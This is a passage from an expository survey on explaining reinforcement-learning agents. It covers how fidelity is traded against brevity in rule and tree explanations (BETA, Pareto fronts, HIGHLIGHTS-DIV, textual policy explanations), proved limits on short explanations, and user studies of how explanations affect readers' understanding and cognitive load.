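The tests so far give a yes or no answer, while information gain gives a degree. It measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the action. Uncertainty is usually measured as entropy, in bits:

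H(A) = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of states in which the policy takes action a. To detect redundancy, the useful quantity is the gain from feature f for a reader who already knows the other features:

gain(f | others) = H(A | others) − H(A | others and f)

A gain of zero means that f is redundant. These are the values for the robot if all states are equally common:

| Feature | Gain on its own | Gain given the other two |
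| --- | --- | --- |
| Battery | 0.66 bits | 0.75 bits |
| Obstacle | 0.66 bits | 0.75 bits |
| Load | 0.06 bits | 0.25 bits |

The last column better reflects how useful the load is, because the load determines the action when the battery is low and the path is clear. The load has little gain on its own, so a researcher who removed low-gain features would remove it first. That would produce the short rules, which are wrong in state 7.

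In the earlier example, a lamp lights up whenever there is a load on board. For a reader who knows about one of them, the other adds 0 bits, so an explanation can leave out either one but not both.

The gain is also an average over states. If the robot were in state 7 or 8 only 1% of the time, the load's gain given the other features could be at most 0.01 bits, no matter how important those states were.

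### Near-identical scenes

A policy summary can waste its few scenes by showing almost the same situation several times. This is likely if an algorithm simply picks the states with the largest gap between the best and worst Q-values, since similar states tend to have similar gaps. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore developed a variant of their summary method, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that favours diverse scenes. It watches the agent act and updates the summary as it goes:

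1. When the summary is full and a new state comes up, find the state in the summary that is most similar to it.
2. Compare the Q-value gaps of these two states.
3. If the new state has the larger gap, put its scene in place of the similar one. Otherwise, leave the summary unchanged.

The basic HIGHLIGHTS method compares each new state with the state in the summary that has the smallest gap between its best and worst action values, so similar states with large gaps can replace all the others. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares each new state only with the state in the summary it most resembles.

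Suppose a summary of the robot has room for two scenes and contains state 5, with a gap of 26, and state 4, with a gap of 2. The robot then reaches state 6, with a gap of 25. The basic method would replace state 4, so both scenes would show the robot recharging a low battery in front of an obstacle. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares state 6 with state 5, which differs only in the load, and rejects state 6.

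But it might reject state 7 for the same reason, since state 7 also differs from state 5 in one feature and its gap is only 3. The robot recharges in state 5 and moves in state 7, so the rejected scene would have shown the viewer something new. A similarity measure based only on states can't separate repeats from exceptions, and one that also compared actions would do better here.

In Amir and Amir's user study, people judged agents' capabilities more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with baseline summaries, and rated the HIGHLIGHTS summaries as more helpful. Favouring diverse scenes improved people's judgements further. This is evidence that avoiding repetition helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the repetition itself, because replacing a repeated scene with a different one adds information while keeping the summary the same length. A separate test could remove the repeated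 scene without replacing it.

### Does redundancy harm readers?

The case for removing surplus content from rules and trees rests mostly on argument. Izza and colleagues warn that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter for a diagnosis, but their experiments, like those of Siala and colleagues and Antony and colleagues, had no human readers.

Educational psychologists have for decades tested a related idea, the redundancy effect, in which people learn less when material repeats information they already have. In one experiment in Chandler and Sweller's *Cognitive Load Theory and the Format of Instruction* (1991), learners who saw only a diagram of blood flowing through the heart, lungs and body did better than those who also got text describing the same flow. The usual explanation is that people use working memory to read the text and match it to the diagram,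 without learning anything new.

Repetition can help in other circumstances. *Verbal Redundancy in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Adesope and Nesbit, 2012) combined the results of many experiments and found that people who heard and read the same words learned somewhat more than people who only heard them, but no more than people who only read them. Kalyuga and colleagues found that extra guidance can help beginners but hinder people who know the subject, which they call the expertise reversal effect. Whether a sentence is redundant therefore depends partly on the reader, and none of the formulas in this section accounts for that.

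The closest parallel in explaining agents would be showing the robot's tree and its exact rules side by side. An operator who understood the tree would gain little from the rules, and might waste effort checking that the two agree. The parallel is weaker for overlapping or removable content within one explanation. Those experiments later tested what people had learned, while an operator may only need to look up an action.

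An overlap without conflict may even help a reader look up an action. A reader who goes through the exact rules from the top finds the action for state 3 in the third rule, "clear path and load", instead of having to continue to the fifth. This shortcut is safe only if the reader knows that no later rule gives a different action. Siala and colleagues show that if no rules conflict, the conditions of any rule that applies are enough to explain the outcome, so a person can read the explanation directly from the rule. If rules do conflict, a correct explanation can be too hard to work out by hand.

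A condition that the logical test would drop can also be worth keeping, because a person may want to know which surprising facts did not change the action, as well as which facts guarantee it. On the tree's path for state 7, "low battery" has no effect on the action, so the exact rules leave it out. But the low battery is why anybody would ask about state 7. The tree shows that the robot moves with a low battery when it has a clear path and a load, while a reader of the exact rules has to notice that "clear path and load" includes that case.

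In the most direct evidence on rules, Lage and colleagues found that repeating a condition had no significant effect on response time or accuracy. Like their result on naming concepts, this may not hold for somebody who uses the same explanation for a whole episode. Repetition might help such a reader remember the rules at first but slow them down later. Nobody seems to have tested this, or whether people predict an agent's actions better from a tree with conditions that could be dropped or from the shorter, overlapping rules that replace it.

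## Choosing between fidelity and brevity when building an explanation

The delivery robot's short rules have five conditions and match the policy in seven of its eight states. The exact rules match it in all eight, but they have ten conditions. Whoever builds the explanation has to decide whether matching the policy in the last state is worth five more conditions. Researchers write this kind of decision as an optimisation problem, usually in one of three forms.

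### Three forms of the problem

Let F(E) be the fidelity of an explanation E, such as its agreement rate, and S(E) its size, such as its number of conditions.

| Form | Explanation to choose |
| --- | --- |
| Size limit | The one with the highest F(E) among those with S(E) ≤ k |
| Fidelity floor | The one with the lowest S(E) among those with F(E) ≥ f |
| Weighted sum | The one with the highest F(E) − λ·S(E) |

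In the weighted sum, λ is how much fidelity an extra condition must add to be worth including. If the only options are the short rules and the exact rules, allowing at most seven conditions selects the short rules, and requiring at least 90% fidelity selects the exact rules. The weighted sum can select either, depending on λ.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that the first two forms describe the same curve. The smallest error possible within size k is at most δ exactly when k is at least the smallest size that achieves an error of δ. Rao measures size by the length of the shortest computer program, but the argument also works when size is the number of conditions, because raising the limit never excludes an explanation that was allowed before. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) uses the third form.

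*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) applies a fidelity floor to each rule separately. Users set a minimum fidelity, a minimum coverage and a maximum length for every rule, and the method looks for the fewest rules that together cover the data. This can be much stricter than a floor for the whole set. The robot's short rules have an overall agreement of 87.5%, but the rule "if the battery is low, recharge" is right in only three of its four states (75%), so a floor of 80% per rule would reject it.

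### Explanations that cannot be improved for free

An explanation is Pareto-optimal if no other explanation is better on one measure without being worse on another. Together, these explanations form the Pareto front. For the robot, suppose that all states are equally common, that the reader can check the rules in any order, that no rules conflict, and that a state without a rule counts as a mismatch. The front then has four points:

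| Conditions | Best agreement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37.5% | Always move |
| 2 | 62.5% | If the battery is low, recharge; if it is high, move |
| 5 | 87.5% | Short rules |
| 10 | 100% | Exact rules |

Having six to nine conditions brings no improvement over five, because an exact set needs five rules with two conditions each.

A point on the front can stand for several explanations. The following rules also have five conditions and 87.5% agreement:

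- If the path is clear, move.
- If the battery is low and there is an obstacle, recharge.
- If the battery is high and there is an obstacle, wait.

They are right in state 7 but wrong in state 8, where the robot recharges because it has a low battery and no load. Agreement and size can't show which of the two mistakes matters more to a reader.

The exact rules add 12.5 percentage points of agreement over the short rules but use five more conditions, a gain of 2.5 points per condition. The weighted sum therefore selects the exact rules if λ is below 2.5 points, the short rules if it is between 2.5 and 8.3, the two-condition rules if it is between 8.3 and 12.5, and "always move" from 12.5 upward.

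The choice also depends on how often the robot is in state 7. If p is that state's share of visits, the exact rules beat the short rules when λ is less than p/5:

| Share of visits to state 7 | Exact rules win if λ is below |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2 points |
| 12.5% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 6 points |

With a penalty of 1 point per condition, the preferred explanation changes when state 7 reaches 5% of visits. The same two explanations of a policy can therefore rank differently for a robot on short trips and one on long routes.

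A weighted sum can also miss points on the front. Suppose that states 7 and 8 each account for 14% of visits, state 5 for 10%, and the other five states for 12.4% each. Deleting the exact rule for "low battery and obstacle" leaves eight conditions and 90% agreement, since only state 5 loses its rule. No smaller set exceeds 86% agreement, so the eight-condition set is on the front. But the exact rules score higher for any λ below 5 points, and the best five-condition rules score higher for any λ above 1.33 points, so the weighted sum never selects the eight-condition set, although a size limit of eight conditions would.

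### BETA: a weighted sum with size limits

BETA (Black Box Explanations through Transparent Approximations) combines two of the forms. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) presents it as a way to explain classifiers with two levels of rules. An outer condition picks out a group of cases, such as patients over 50, and inner rules describe what the model does within that group.

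These are four of the five terms in its objective, with their values for the robot if the recording contains each state once:

| Term | What it counts | Short rules | Exact rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement | Cases where a rule applies but gives the wrong output | 1 | 0 |
| Overlap | Cases shared by two rules, with each pair of rules counted in both orders | 0 | 4 |
| Coverage | Cases to which at least one rule applies | 8 | 8 |
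| Conditions | Conditions in all the rules, outer and inner | 5 | 10 |

The fifth term counts features that appear in both outer conditions and inner rules, to keep the two levels distinct. BETA rewards coverage and penalises the other terms, with a separate weight for each term. It also has hard limits on the number of rules, the number of groups, and the length of the longest outer or inner part of a rule. The user sets the limits and can set the weights.

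The coverage term is necessary because disagreement is counted only in cases that have a rule, so an empty rule set would have no disagreement. The overlap term is more questionable because it penalises the exact rules for states 3 and 6, although the overlapping rules there give the same action.

Finding the best rule set is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is always fast on large problems. Even the robot's three features allow 26 combinations of conditions and 78 possible rules, which can form about 3 × 10²³ sets. The proof sketch relies on the objective being submodular, which means that a rule adds less when the set already contains more rules. For example, a new rule adds little coverage if other rules already apply to most of its cases. Maximising such functions is NP-hard in general. Even choosing a fixed number of sets that together cover the most cases is NP-hard.

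BETA therefore uses a local search. It starts with the best single rule, then removes or exchanges rules as long as each change improves the objective by a minimum factor. It repeats the search on the rules it has not used and keeps the best result, which is guaranteed to score at least about one fifth of the highest possible score.

Reaching one fifth of the best score does not guarantee any level of fidelity, because the score includes large constants that keep every term positive. With the robot's eight states and 26 combinations, the disagreement term is 5,408 minus the number of disagreements. The short rules score 5,407 on this term, and three rules that gave the wrong action in every state would still score 5,400.

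Lakkaraju and Caruana used BETA to explain a five-layer neural network that classified about 33,000 people as depressed or healthy from their medical histories. With small numbers of rules, BETA matched the network's predictions more often than competing methods did. It reached about 85% agreement with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the others needed at least 20. It also needed five groups to reach that level of agreement, compared with about 20 for LIME, which fits a simple model around each of several individual cases. BETA's rules covered 95% to 98% of people, with an overlap of 1% to 2%.

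Such rules are still long for a person to check, and they give the wrong answer for about one person in seven. In an online study with 33 participants, participants answered 94.5% of questions about the network correctly in an average of 160 seconds using BETA's rules, and 83.7% in 369 seconds using an ordered list from another method. The explanations differed in both format and size, so the study can't show how much each contributed to the difference.

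More thorough searches can also take much longer. In one environment, *ORCAID* took 30 minutes to learn compact rules for a trained policy, while an ordinary decision tree took 15 seconds.

### Text explanations of trained agents

Unlike a classifier's mistake, which affects one case, an agent's mistake can ruin the rest of a run. For this reason, *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measures both fidelity and return for explanations of trained agents. It uses three standard tasks (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and driving a car up a hill) and a simulated phone network in which agents tilt antennas.

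Their method turns about 10,000 recorded steps into text and then into rules:

1. Divide each feature into levels, such as low, medium and high. The thresholds come from a small decision tree that predicts the action from that feature alone.
2. For each action, collect the states where the agent took it and group similar ones.
3. In each group, keep the most frequent combinations of levels until they make up 70% of the group. Then keep only the features whose level is the same in all of them.
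4. Write the result as text, for example "I do this when interference is low and throughput is high, or when ...".
5. Turn each clause into a rule, weighted by how often the agent takes that action when the clause holds. If several clauses apply, choose the action with the highest total weight. If none applies, use the closest clause.

Terra and colleagues measured length as the number of clauses. A clause is everything between one "or" and the next, so it can contain several conditions. Duplicates are clauses that appear under more than one action, so they are conflicts. They also measured coverage and fidelity (accuracy and F1), and used the rules to choose actions for ten episodes to measure return.

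These are averages over the tasks, except that return leaves out the phone network, which was too expensive to simulate repeatedly:

| Levels per feature | Clauses | Duplicates | States without a clause | F1 | Return (normalised) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 14.8 | 2.9 | 2.1% | 59.1 | −39.1 |
| 3 | 15.7 | 1.3 | 4.0% | 70.4 | −36.6 |
| 4 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 5.6% | 69.9 | −29.0 |
| 5 | 20.3 | 0.8 | 5.0% | 75.1 | −32.5 |
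| 6 | 21.3 | 0.6 | 5.5% | 75.1 | −34.7 |
| 7 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 6.7% | 74.3 | −36.7 |

Going from two levels to six raised fidelity and reduced duplicates, but made the text 6.5 clauses longer. If length and F1 are the only criteria, the Pareto front consists of two, three and five levels. Four levels give longer text than three and a slightly lower F1, and six give longer text than five with the same F1. Going from two levels to three adds 0.9 clauses and 11.3 points of F1, while going from three to five adds 4.6 clauses and 4.7 points. Three levels are therefore the best choice if the minimum F1 gain that justifies an extra clause is between roughly 1 and 12.5 points.

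As a researcher includes more measures, the Pareto front rules out fewer options. For example, the option with seven levels has the fewest duplicates and the one with four has the best return, so both belong on the front if those measures are included.

The number of clauses probably understates how much harder an explanation becomes to read as levels are added. The reader also has to know what "very low" or "below medium" stands for, and the clause count doesn't include this. Each clause in the sample text for the phone network has five conditions, so 21 such clauses would contain more than 100 conditions.

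The results for the car show why the choice of fidelity measure matters. With two levels, the rules had an accuracy of 87.9% but an F1 of only 60.9. Going to five levels added eight clauses and raised F1 by 26 points, but it raised accuracy by less than four. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might not have thought the extra clauses worthwhile.

An older method, Autonomous Policy Explanation, keeps every combination of levels that occurs instead of only the frequent ones. In the spacecraft task, its explanations averaged 57 clauses and an F1 of 35.1, compared with 24 clauses and an F1 of 28.9 for the new method across the settings tested. It produced no explanation for the pole and the car because every combination of levels occurred with at least one of the actions.

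Terra and colleagues then tried two refinements that adjust the thresholds that separate levels. The first trains a small tree to separate the actions in the states behind each duplicated clause, then tries that tree's thresholds. The second moves each threshold up or down and keeps changes that raise F1.

| | Clauses | Duplicates | F1 | Return (normalised) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks, six levels | 21.3 | 0.60 | 75.1 | −31.7 |
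| With duplicates cut | 20.6 | 0.35 | 75.1 | −35.6 |
| With F1 raised | 22.3 | 0.80 | 76.2 | −30.7 |
| Car, five levels | 15.7 | 1.9 | 87.0 | −68.8 |
| With duplicates cut | 15.6 | 0.9 | 87.7 | −63.2 |
| With F1 raised | 18.7 | 3.5 | 88.9 | −63.4 |

Adjusting the thresholds to cut duplicates made the text slightly shorter without lowering F1. Raising F1 involved a trade-off: for the car, F1 rose by two points, but the text gained three clauses and 1.6 duplicates. The effects on average return are less certain. The same unrefined six-level rules scored −34.7 in one comparison and −31.7 in the other, so differences of a few points may mean little.

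In the phone network, the more faithful rules were worse at the task. Rules with two levels and 17 clauses had an F1 of 59.3 and received a reward of 0.544 per step, close to the original agent's 0.554. Rules with six levels and 20 clauses had an F1 of 70.7 but received only 0.505. The rules also did badly at balancing the pole and landing the spacecraft. Terra and colleagues attribute this to wrong actions in a few critical states.

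The experiments did not test any readers, so the claim that long explanations are tiring is an assumption. The results also can't show whether a reader would prefer 15 clauses with an F1 of 59 or 20 clauses with an F1 of 75, or would find either explanation usable.

### Why the weight is hard to fix

Yuan and colleagues let users set the parameters because they think nobody can know in advance which trade-off suits a given problem and user.

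Fidelity and size have different units. BETA counts disagreements in cases and size in conditions, so the balance between them depends on how much data there is. Suppose that each disagreement and each condition has a weight of 1, and ignore overlap. If the recording contains each of the robot's states once, the short rules have a penalty of 6 (1 disagreement plus 5 conditions) and the exact rules have a penalty of 10, so BETA chooses the short rules. If it contains each state 100 times, the penalties are 105 and 10, so BETA chooses the exact rules. Using the agreement rate instead removes this dependence on the amount of data, but somebody still has to decide how many percentage points of agreement should offset one condition.

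An extra rule, such as the one for state 7, takes a newcomer more effort than it takes an experienced operator. Researchers could estimate this effort from reading times, as COGAM did for parts of a chart, but an average over many readers may suit few of them.

Size is also only a proxy for effort, and it depends on the format. If all states are equally common, the exception for state 7 adds 2.5 points of fidelity per condition in rules that can be checked in any order, but 6.25 in an ordered list, where it takes only two more conditions. With a threshold of 4 points per condition, the exception would therefore go in the list but not in the rules, although the reader would learn the same fact from both.

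Average fidelity gives little weight to rare states, and some methods for finding compact rules drop them altogether. The method of Yuan and colleagues discards any remaining rule that would add less than 0.5% of the cases. BETA can take its candidates from a program that finds frequent combinations of conditions, so a rare combination might never become a candidate.

Rao distinguishes average error from worst-case error, which is the largest error in any state. Worst-case error keeps mistakes in rare states from being averaged away, but it is too coarse for agents with a few discrete actions. If the short rules differ from the agent's policy in a single state, they get the worst possible score, the same as rules that are wrong in every state.

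Weighting states by importance is a compromise between fidelity and brevity. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) estimate importance by running an agent many times and replacing its decisions in a random set of states with a default action, such as repeating the previous action. A state ranks high if runs tend to succeed when the agent makes its own decision there and fail when it doesn't. In the pole-balancing task, the pole is upright most of the time, but the agent's decisions matter most when the pole is about to fall. Pouget and colleagues suggest that such a ranking could show where an approximation of a policy has to be most accurate.

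Ranking states individually can miss those that matter only in combination. In *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2024) restored an agent's decisions in groups of states in the Atari game Krull. This recovered more of the agent's return than ranking states individually or by how often they occurred. They infer that some states are neither common nor important individually but have a large effect together.

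### Proved limits on short explanations

Better search methods can find shorter explanations, but mathematicians have proved limits that no method can overcome. These limits depend heavily on what counts as an explanation.

The most general result follows almost directly from Rao's definition of a model's complexity as the length of the shortest program that behaves exactly like it. An explanation with a clearly lower complexity must differ from the model on at least one input, because otherwise it would be a shorter program for the model. A large network can still have a short, exact explanation. If a network with a million parameters had learned the robot's policy, four lines would still describe it exactly. The theorem also guarantees only that there is at least one mismatch, which could be in a state that never occurs.

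Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things can't all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. In simplified form, their inequality is

average of −log₂ Q(y) + average length of the explanation in bits ≥ average complexity of y

Here y is the correct output and Q(y) is the probability the system gives it. The complexity of y is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. The full version includes a constant and a small logarithmic term. A completely faithful explanation lets a reader compute all the system's probabilities. Likely outputs can then have short codes, so it takes only about −log₂ Q(y) more bits to identify y. The explanation and the code together describe y, so their total length can't be less than y's complexity.

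If y takes 1,000 bits to describe and the system gives it a probability of 1/8, the code takes 3 bits and the explanation needs roughly 997 bits, or about 140 characters at seven bits each. The inequality is most informative for systems with long outputs, such as text or images. It is almost uninformative for single actions of the robot, because specifying one of its three actions takes at most two bits. It also applies only to completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful ones to future work and recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

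Other limits allow some error but apply to a particular format. Yang and Tan (2020), in *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form*, study sets of rules that all give the answer "yes", with "no" as the default. The hardest example is parity, where the answer is yes if an odd number of features are on. Changing any feature changes the answer, so each rule in an exact set has to mention every feature and applies to only one input. With 20 features, an exact set needs 524,288 rules.

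Accepting errors can greatly reduce the number of rules. Yang and Tan split the features into two halves and answer yes if either half has an odd number on, which is right for 75% of inputs and takes only 1,024 rules. High fidelity still takes many rules. They cite a result by Boppana and Håstad that matching parity on 99% of inputs takes at least 2^(n/16) rules for n features, which is more than a million for 320 features. But the words "an odd number of features are on" describe parity exactly for any n. The limit therefore applies to one way of writing rules, and an explanation can avoid it if the reader understands "odd".

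For decision trees, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, prove that only three cases are possible. They consider yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent brakes, and trees whose tests come from a fixed, simple family:

- For some distributions of states, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the right answers.
- Trees can get as close as anyone likes, but no limit on their depth works for every distribution.
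- A single fixed depth is enough for any desired accuracy and any distribution.

Suppose an agent brakes whenever it is inside a circle. A tree that tests only the agent's horizontal position can't describe the circle, which is the first case. A tree that tests which side of a line the agent is on can describe it, but may need more and more lines if the agent spends most of its time close to the edge. If the agent never comes within a certain distance of the edge, a polygon with a fixed number of sides separates the inside from the outside, which is the third case.

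The third case means that higher fidelity doesn't always require an ever larger tree. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the fixed depth is small enough for a person to follow, and it doesn't provide a way to find the tree. It is also of little use for policies with only a few yes-or-no features. A tree that tests all three of the robot's features is always exact, so the robot belongs to the third case.

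### Ways around the choice

One response is to give the reader both explanations in layers. The robot's short rules could come first, followed by the exception to the first rule: "If the battery is low, recharge, unless the path is clear and there is a load, in which case move." This takes seven conditions instead of ten and is right in every state. A reader in a hurry can skip the exception and still know where the short version fails. *Context-Adaptive Inference* similarly recommends marking the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. Yuan and colleagues arrange their rules in a tree, where rules with the same first conditions share a branch, so a reader can start with the broad divisions.

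Another response is to explain one decision at a time. A local explanation has to be faithful only in a small region, so it can be much simpler than a global one. For state 7, "clear path and load" is enough. But a supervisor who needs an explanation at every step may have to read more in total, and the separate explanations may not show how the policy works as a whole. *Context-Adaptive Inference* advises researchers to report how they define each region, how often the local explanation fits acceptably, and where it disagrees with the global one.

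An explanation can also adapt to the reader's question. In BETA's interactive version, the user names the features of interest and the method builds its outer conditions from them. Lakkaraju and Caruana tested this with 11 people, using the same five questions from their main study. The average answer time fell from 160 to 78 seconds, and accuracy rose from 94.5% to 98.3%. But the researchers had chosen the right features for each question in advance, so the times exclude the work of choosing them, which may be difficult for someone who doesn't yet know which features matter.

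The other option is to make the policy itself simpler. Pouget and colleagues kept an agent's own decisions only in the most important states and used the default action everywhere else, without any retraining. These are the smallest shares that preserved 90% of the original return:

| Task | States with the agent's own decision | Steps with the agent's own decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pole balancing | 31% | 22% |
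| Pong | 21% | 42% |
| Grid navigation | 49% | 76% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 99% |

In StarGunner, the agent still made its own decision at almost every step, so its policy was hardly simplified. In six of the 23 Atari games, the simplified agent never recovered 90% of the return. The evaluation involved no readers, and a list of important states doesn't explain why the agent acts as it does in them.

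Training a policy in a readable form from the start replaces this trade-off with one between simplicity and return. If an engineer installed the short rules as the robot's controller, the rules would be a completely faithful explanation with only five conditions, but the robot would lose 2 in expected return each time it recharged in state 7. Kohler and colleagues found that the return lost by using a simple policy depends on the task. Only people who can replace the policy have this option, so an auditor explaining somebody else's trained agent still has to choose between fidelity and brevity.

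## Experiments with fuller and shorter explanations

The methods in the previous section weigh the number of conditions against the number of mismatches, but neither count measures how a longer explanation affects the reader. Researchers test this by giving different people different amounts of explanation, then comparing how well they understand the agent, how much effort they report and how much they trust it.

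### Two explanations of one game-playing agent

For *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues ran such an experiment with 124 people who were not computer science students and had never taken a course in AI. The participants followed an agent that controls a tank in a simple strategy game. At each turn, the agent chooses which of a few nearby objects to attack. It gains points when enemies take damage and loses points when friends do.

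Each person worked through 14 of the agent's decisions in a session of about two hours. They predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group got no explanation. A second saw saliency maps, which showed how strongly properties such as an object's size or health affected the agent's estimates. A third saw reward bars, a form of reward decomposition with one bar for each of six sources of points. The fourth group saw both.

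At the end, everyone described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions to measure each person's mental model, or understanding, of the agent. They gave 25 points for each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, with small bonuses and deductions for other remarks.

Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none. The paper's test results imply a gap of about 23 points. The paper reports no direct test of both explanations against bars alone, so this result doesn't show that two explanations are better than one. People who saw bars scored significantly higher than people who didn't (p = 0.012), while the evidence that maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086). *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, 2019) reports the same main result, but evidently from the same experiment, so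 it is not a replication.

The bars also revealed a flaw that would be hard to see from the agent's actions. The agent had sometimes attacked friends at random during training, so its estimates still included losses from harming friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. Only eight people noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars.

### What the extra material cost

The two groups that saw reward bars rated mental demand significantly higher on the NASA-TLX questionnaire than the group that saw only maps, by about half a standard deviation. This comparison left out the people who saw no explanation, so it does not show whether having an explanation was more demanding than having none.

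For time pressure, Anderson and colleagues estimated what the combined group would report if the effects of the two explanations simply added up:

expected rating = maps only + bars only − no explanation

The combined group's actual ratings were significantly higher than this. However, that group could look at four rows of saliency maps, while the maps-only group had one, so the excess may come from the additional maps and not from the difficulty of combining two kinds of explanation. Participants also had to say which map or bar mattered most, and the combined group had to answer for both maps and bars, so some of the load came from the study's procedure.

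A better description of the agent did not reliably lead to better predictions. At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the group given both explanations was the least accurate of the four, and the group given none was the most accurate. At decision 6, one person without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Someone with both explanations tried to consider the agent's health, which objects were enemies and how healthy those enemies were, and predicted the wrong target.

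Anderson and colleagues attribute these results to too much information. Chance could also explain some of them. With four groups and 14 decisions, each group would come last three or four times on average even if the explanations made no difference, and the paper reports no significance test for these three decisions. People also predicted each decision before seeing its explanation, so the test measured what they had learned from earlier explanations. No group clearly improved during the session.

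In other situations, the bars seemed to help. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, which most people did not expect. At all three decisions with an enemy tank, both groups that saw the bars predicted better than the two groups that didn't. But at two of the three, no group did better than random guessing.

The bars may have both helped and hindered people by leading them to think about the explanation. Many people who had seen the bars predicted the next action by imagining what the next set would look like. When they justified their predictions, people in the bars-only group mentioned the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups did, perhaps because thinking about the bars left them less time to look at the game.

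### When an explanation saves work

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) found that people given an explanation reported a lower cognitive load than people without one. The researchers recruited 70 people online and showed them an agent making coffee in a game world. They had trained the agent in a world that never changed, then altered that world in four ways, and the agent went wrong each time. Participants had to work out what had changed, and the recipes were invented so that common sense would not give the answer away.

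All participants watched a video of the agent and saw four snapshots from it. Next to each snapshot, the 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated image of what the world should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. The images came from a reverse world model, a network that predicts the previous state from the current state and the action that led to it. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

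| What the researchers did | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked access to an object it needed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an object it needed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The explanation group also had significantly lower unweighted NASA-TLX scores. They had more to look at but took about as long per scenario (3.55 minutes compared with 3.68).

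The task suited this explanation unusually well because each failure came from a difference between the real world and the one the agent expected, and the explanation showed pictures of the two side by side. The result might not carry over to other questions, such as what the agent will do next. The study also compared the explanation only with no explanation, so it can't show whether two images would have worked as well as four.

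The two experiments are compatible because an addition to an explanation has two effects on its reader:

change in load = effort of reading the addition − effort the addition saves

In the coffee task, people without the generated images had to guess what the agent had expected and search the video for clues. People with the images could avoid much of that work by comparing two pictures. In the strategy game, people could make a reasonable prediction from a small map, so an explanation could save them less work. Four rows of saliency maps and a set of bars gave them a lot to read about a decision the agent had already made.

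The same addition can therefore raise one reader's cognitive load and lower another's. Suppose the table that splits the delivery robot's expected return into deliveries and battery takes 30 seconds to read. It might save an engineer five minutes of searching the logs, but it saves no time for an operator who only wants to know the next action.

In both experiments, each person saw only one version, so the load ratings have the same weakness as those in the typing experiment described earlier.

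### Better scenes or more information per scene

Replacing some of an explanation's content can also improve it without making it longer. Huber and colleagues tested this, along with adding saliency maps, in the study of policy summaries mentioned earlier. They showed 133 people videos of three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. Every summary had five scenes. For half the participants, the researchers picked scenes at random from the agent's play, so common situations were the most likely to appear. The other half saw scenes that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected for importance and variety. About half the people in each group also saw saliency maps laid over the video.

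In one task, people picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right choices and losing them for wrong ones. In the other, they saw two agents at a time and chose which should play for them, earning a bonus if they picked the better one. Guessing would be right half the time. The satisfaction ratings, from 1 to 5, are for the first task.

| Scenes | Saliency maps | Score for objects | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction |
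| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Selected | No | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Selected | Yes | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Selecting the scenes helped more than adding maps. With selected scenes, the maps made almost no difference to any of these results. With random scenes, they may have helped people choose an agent (p = 0.062), but the score for objects fell by half. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps improved the scores, and got p = 0.965 for the object score. A test in the other direction would have given about 0.035, so the maps may have caused the drop.

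People who saw selected scenes with maps also wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies than people who saw the same scenes without maps, though the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.088). They more often recognised that the agents paid attention mainly to the area around Pac-Man. But fewer than a third of the justifications in the groups with maps mentioned the highlighting. In pilot tests, some people thought that an agent with widely scattered attention must be good because it considered more information, when it had not yet learned what was important.

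The researchers recorded time, confidence and satisfaction, which are only indirect evidence of effort. The experiment also used only one game and one kind of saliency map. Saliency maps on a video are probably harder to follow than still ones.

### Evidence from outside reinforcement learning

Two studies of other systems come closer to separating how accurate an explanation is from how much it contains. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) explained a music recommender to 17 people. They varied soundness, which is how truthfully an explanation describes the system, and completeness, which is how much of the system it describes.

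The recommender chose songs by a vote of 100 decision trees. The soundest explanation showed a sample of those trees, the medium version a single tree trained to imitate them, and the least sound version a tree with only one test. These simplified trees are surrogates, so soundness here is close to fidelity, although the researchers did not report an agreement rate. To vary completeness, the researchers showed more or fewer of the listeners with similar taste and added or left out information such as a diagram of the whole process.

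| Soundness | Completeness | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Three of the four best scores for understanding; most trust |
| Medium | Medium | Most scores for understanding near the bottom |
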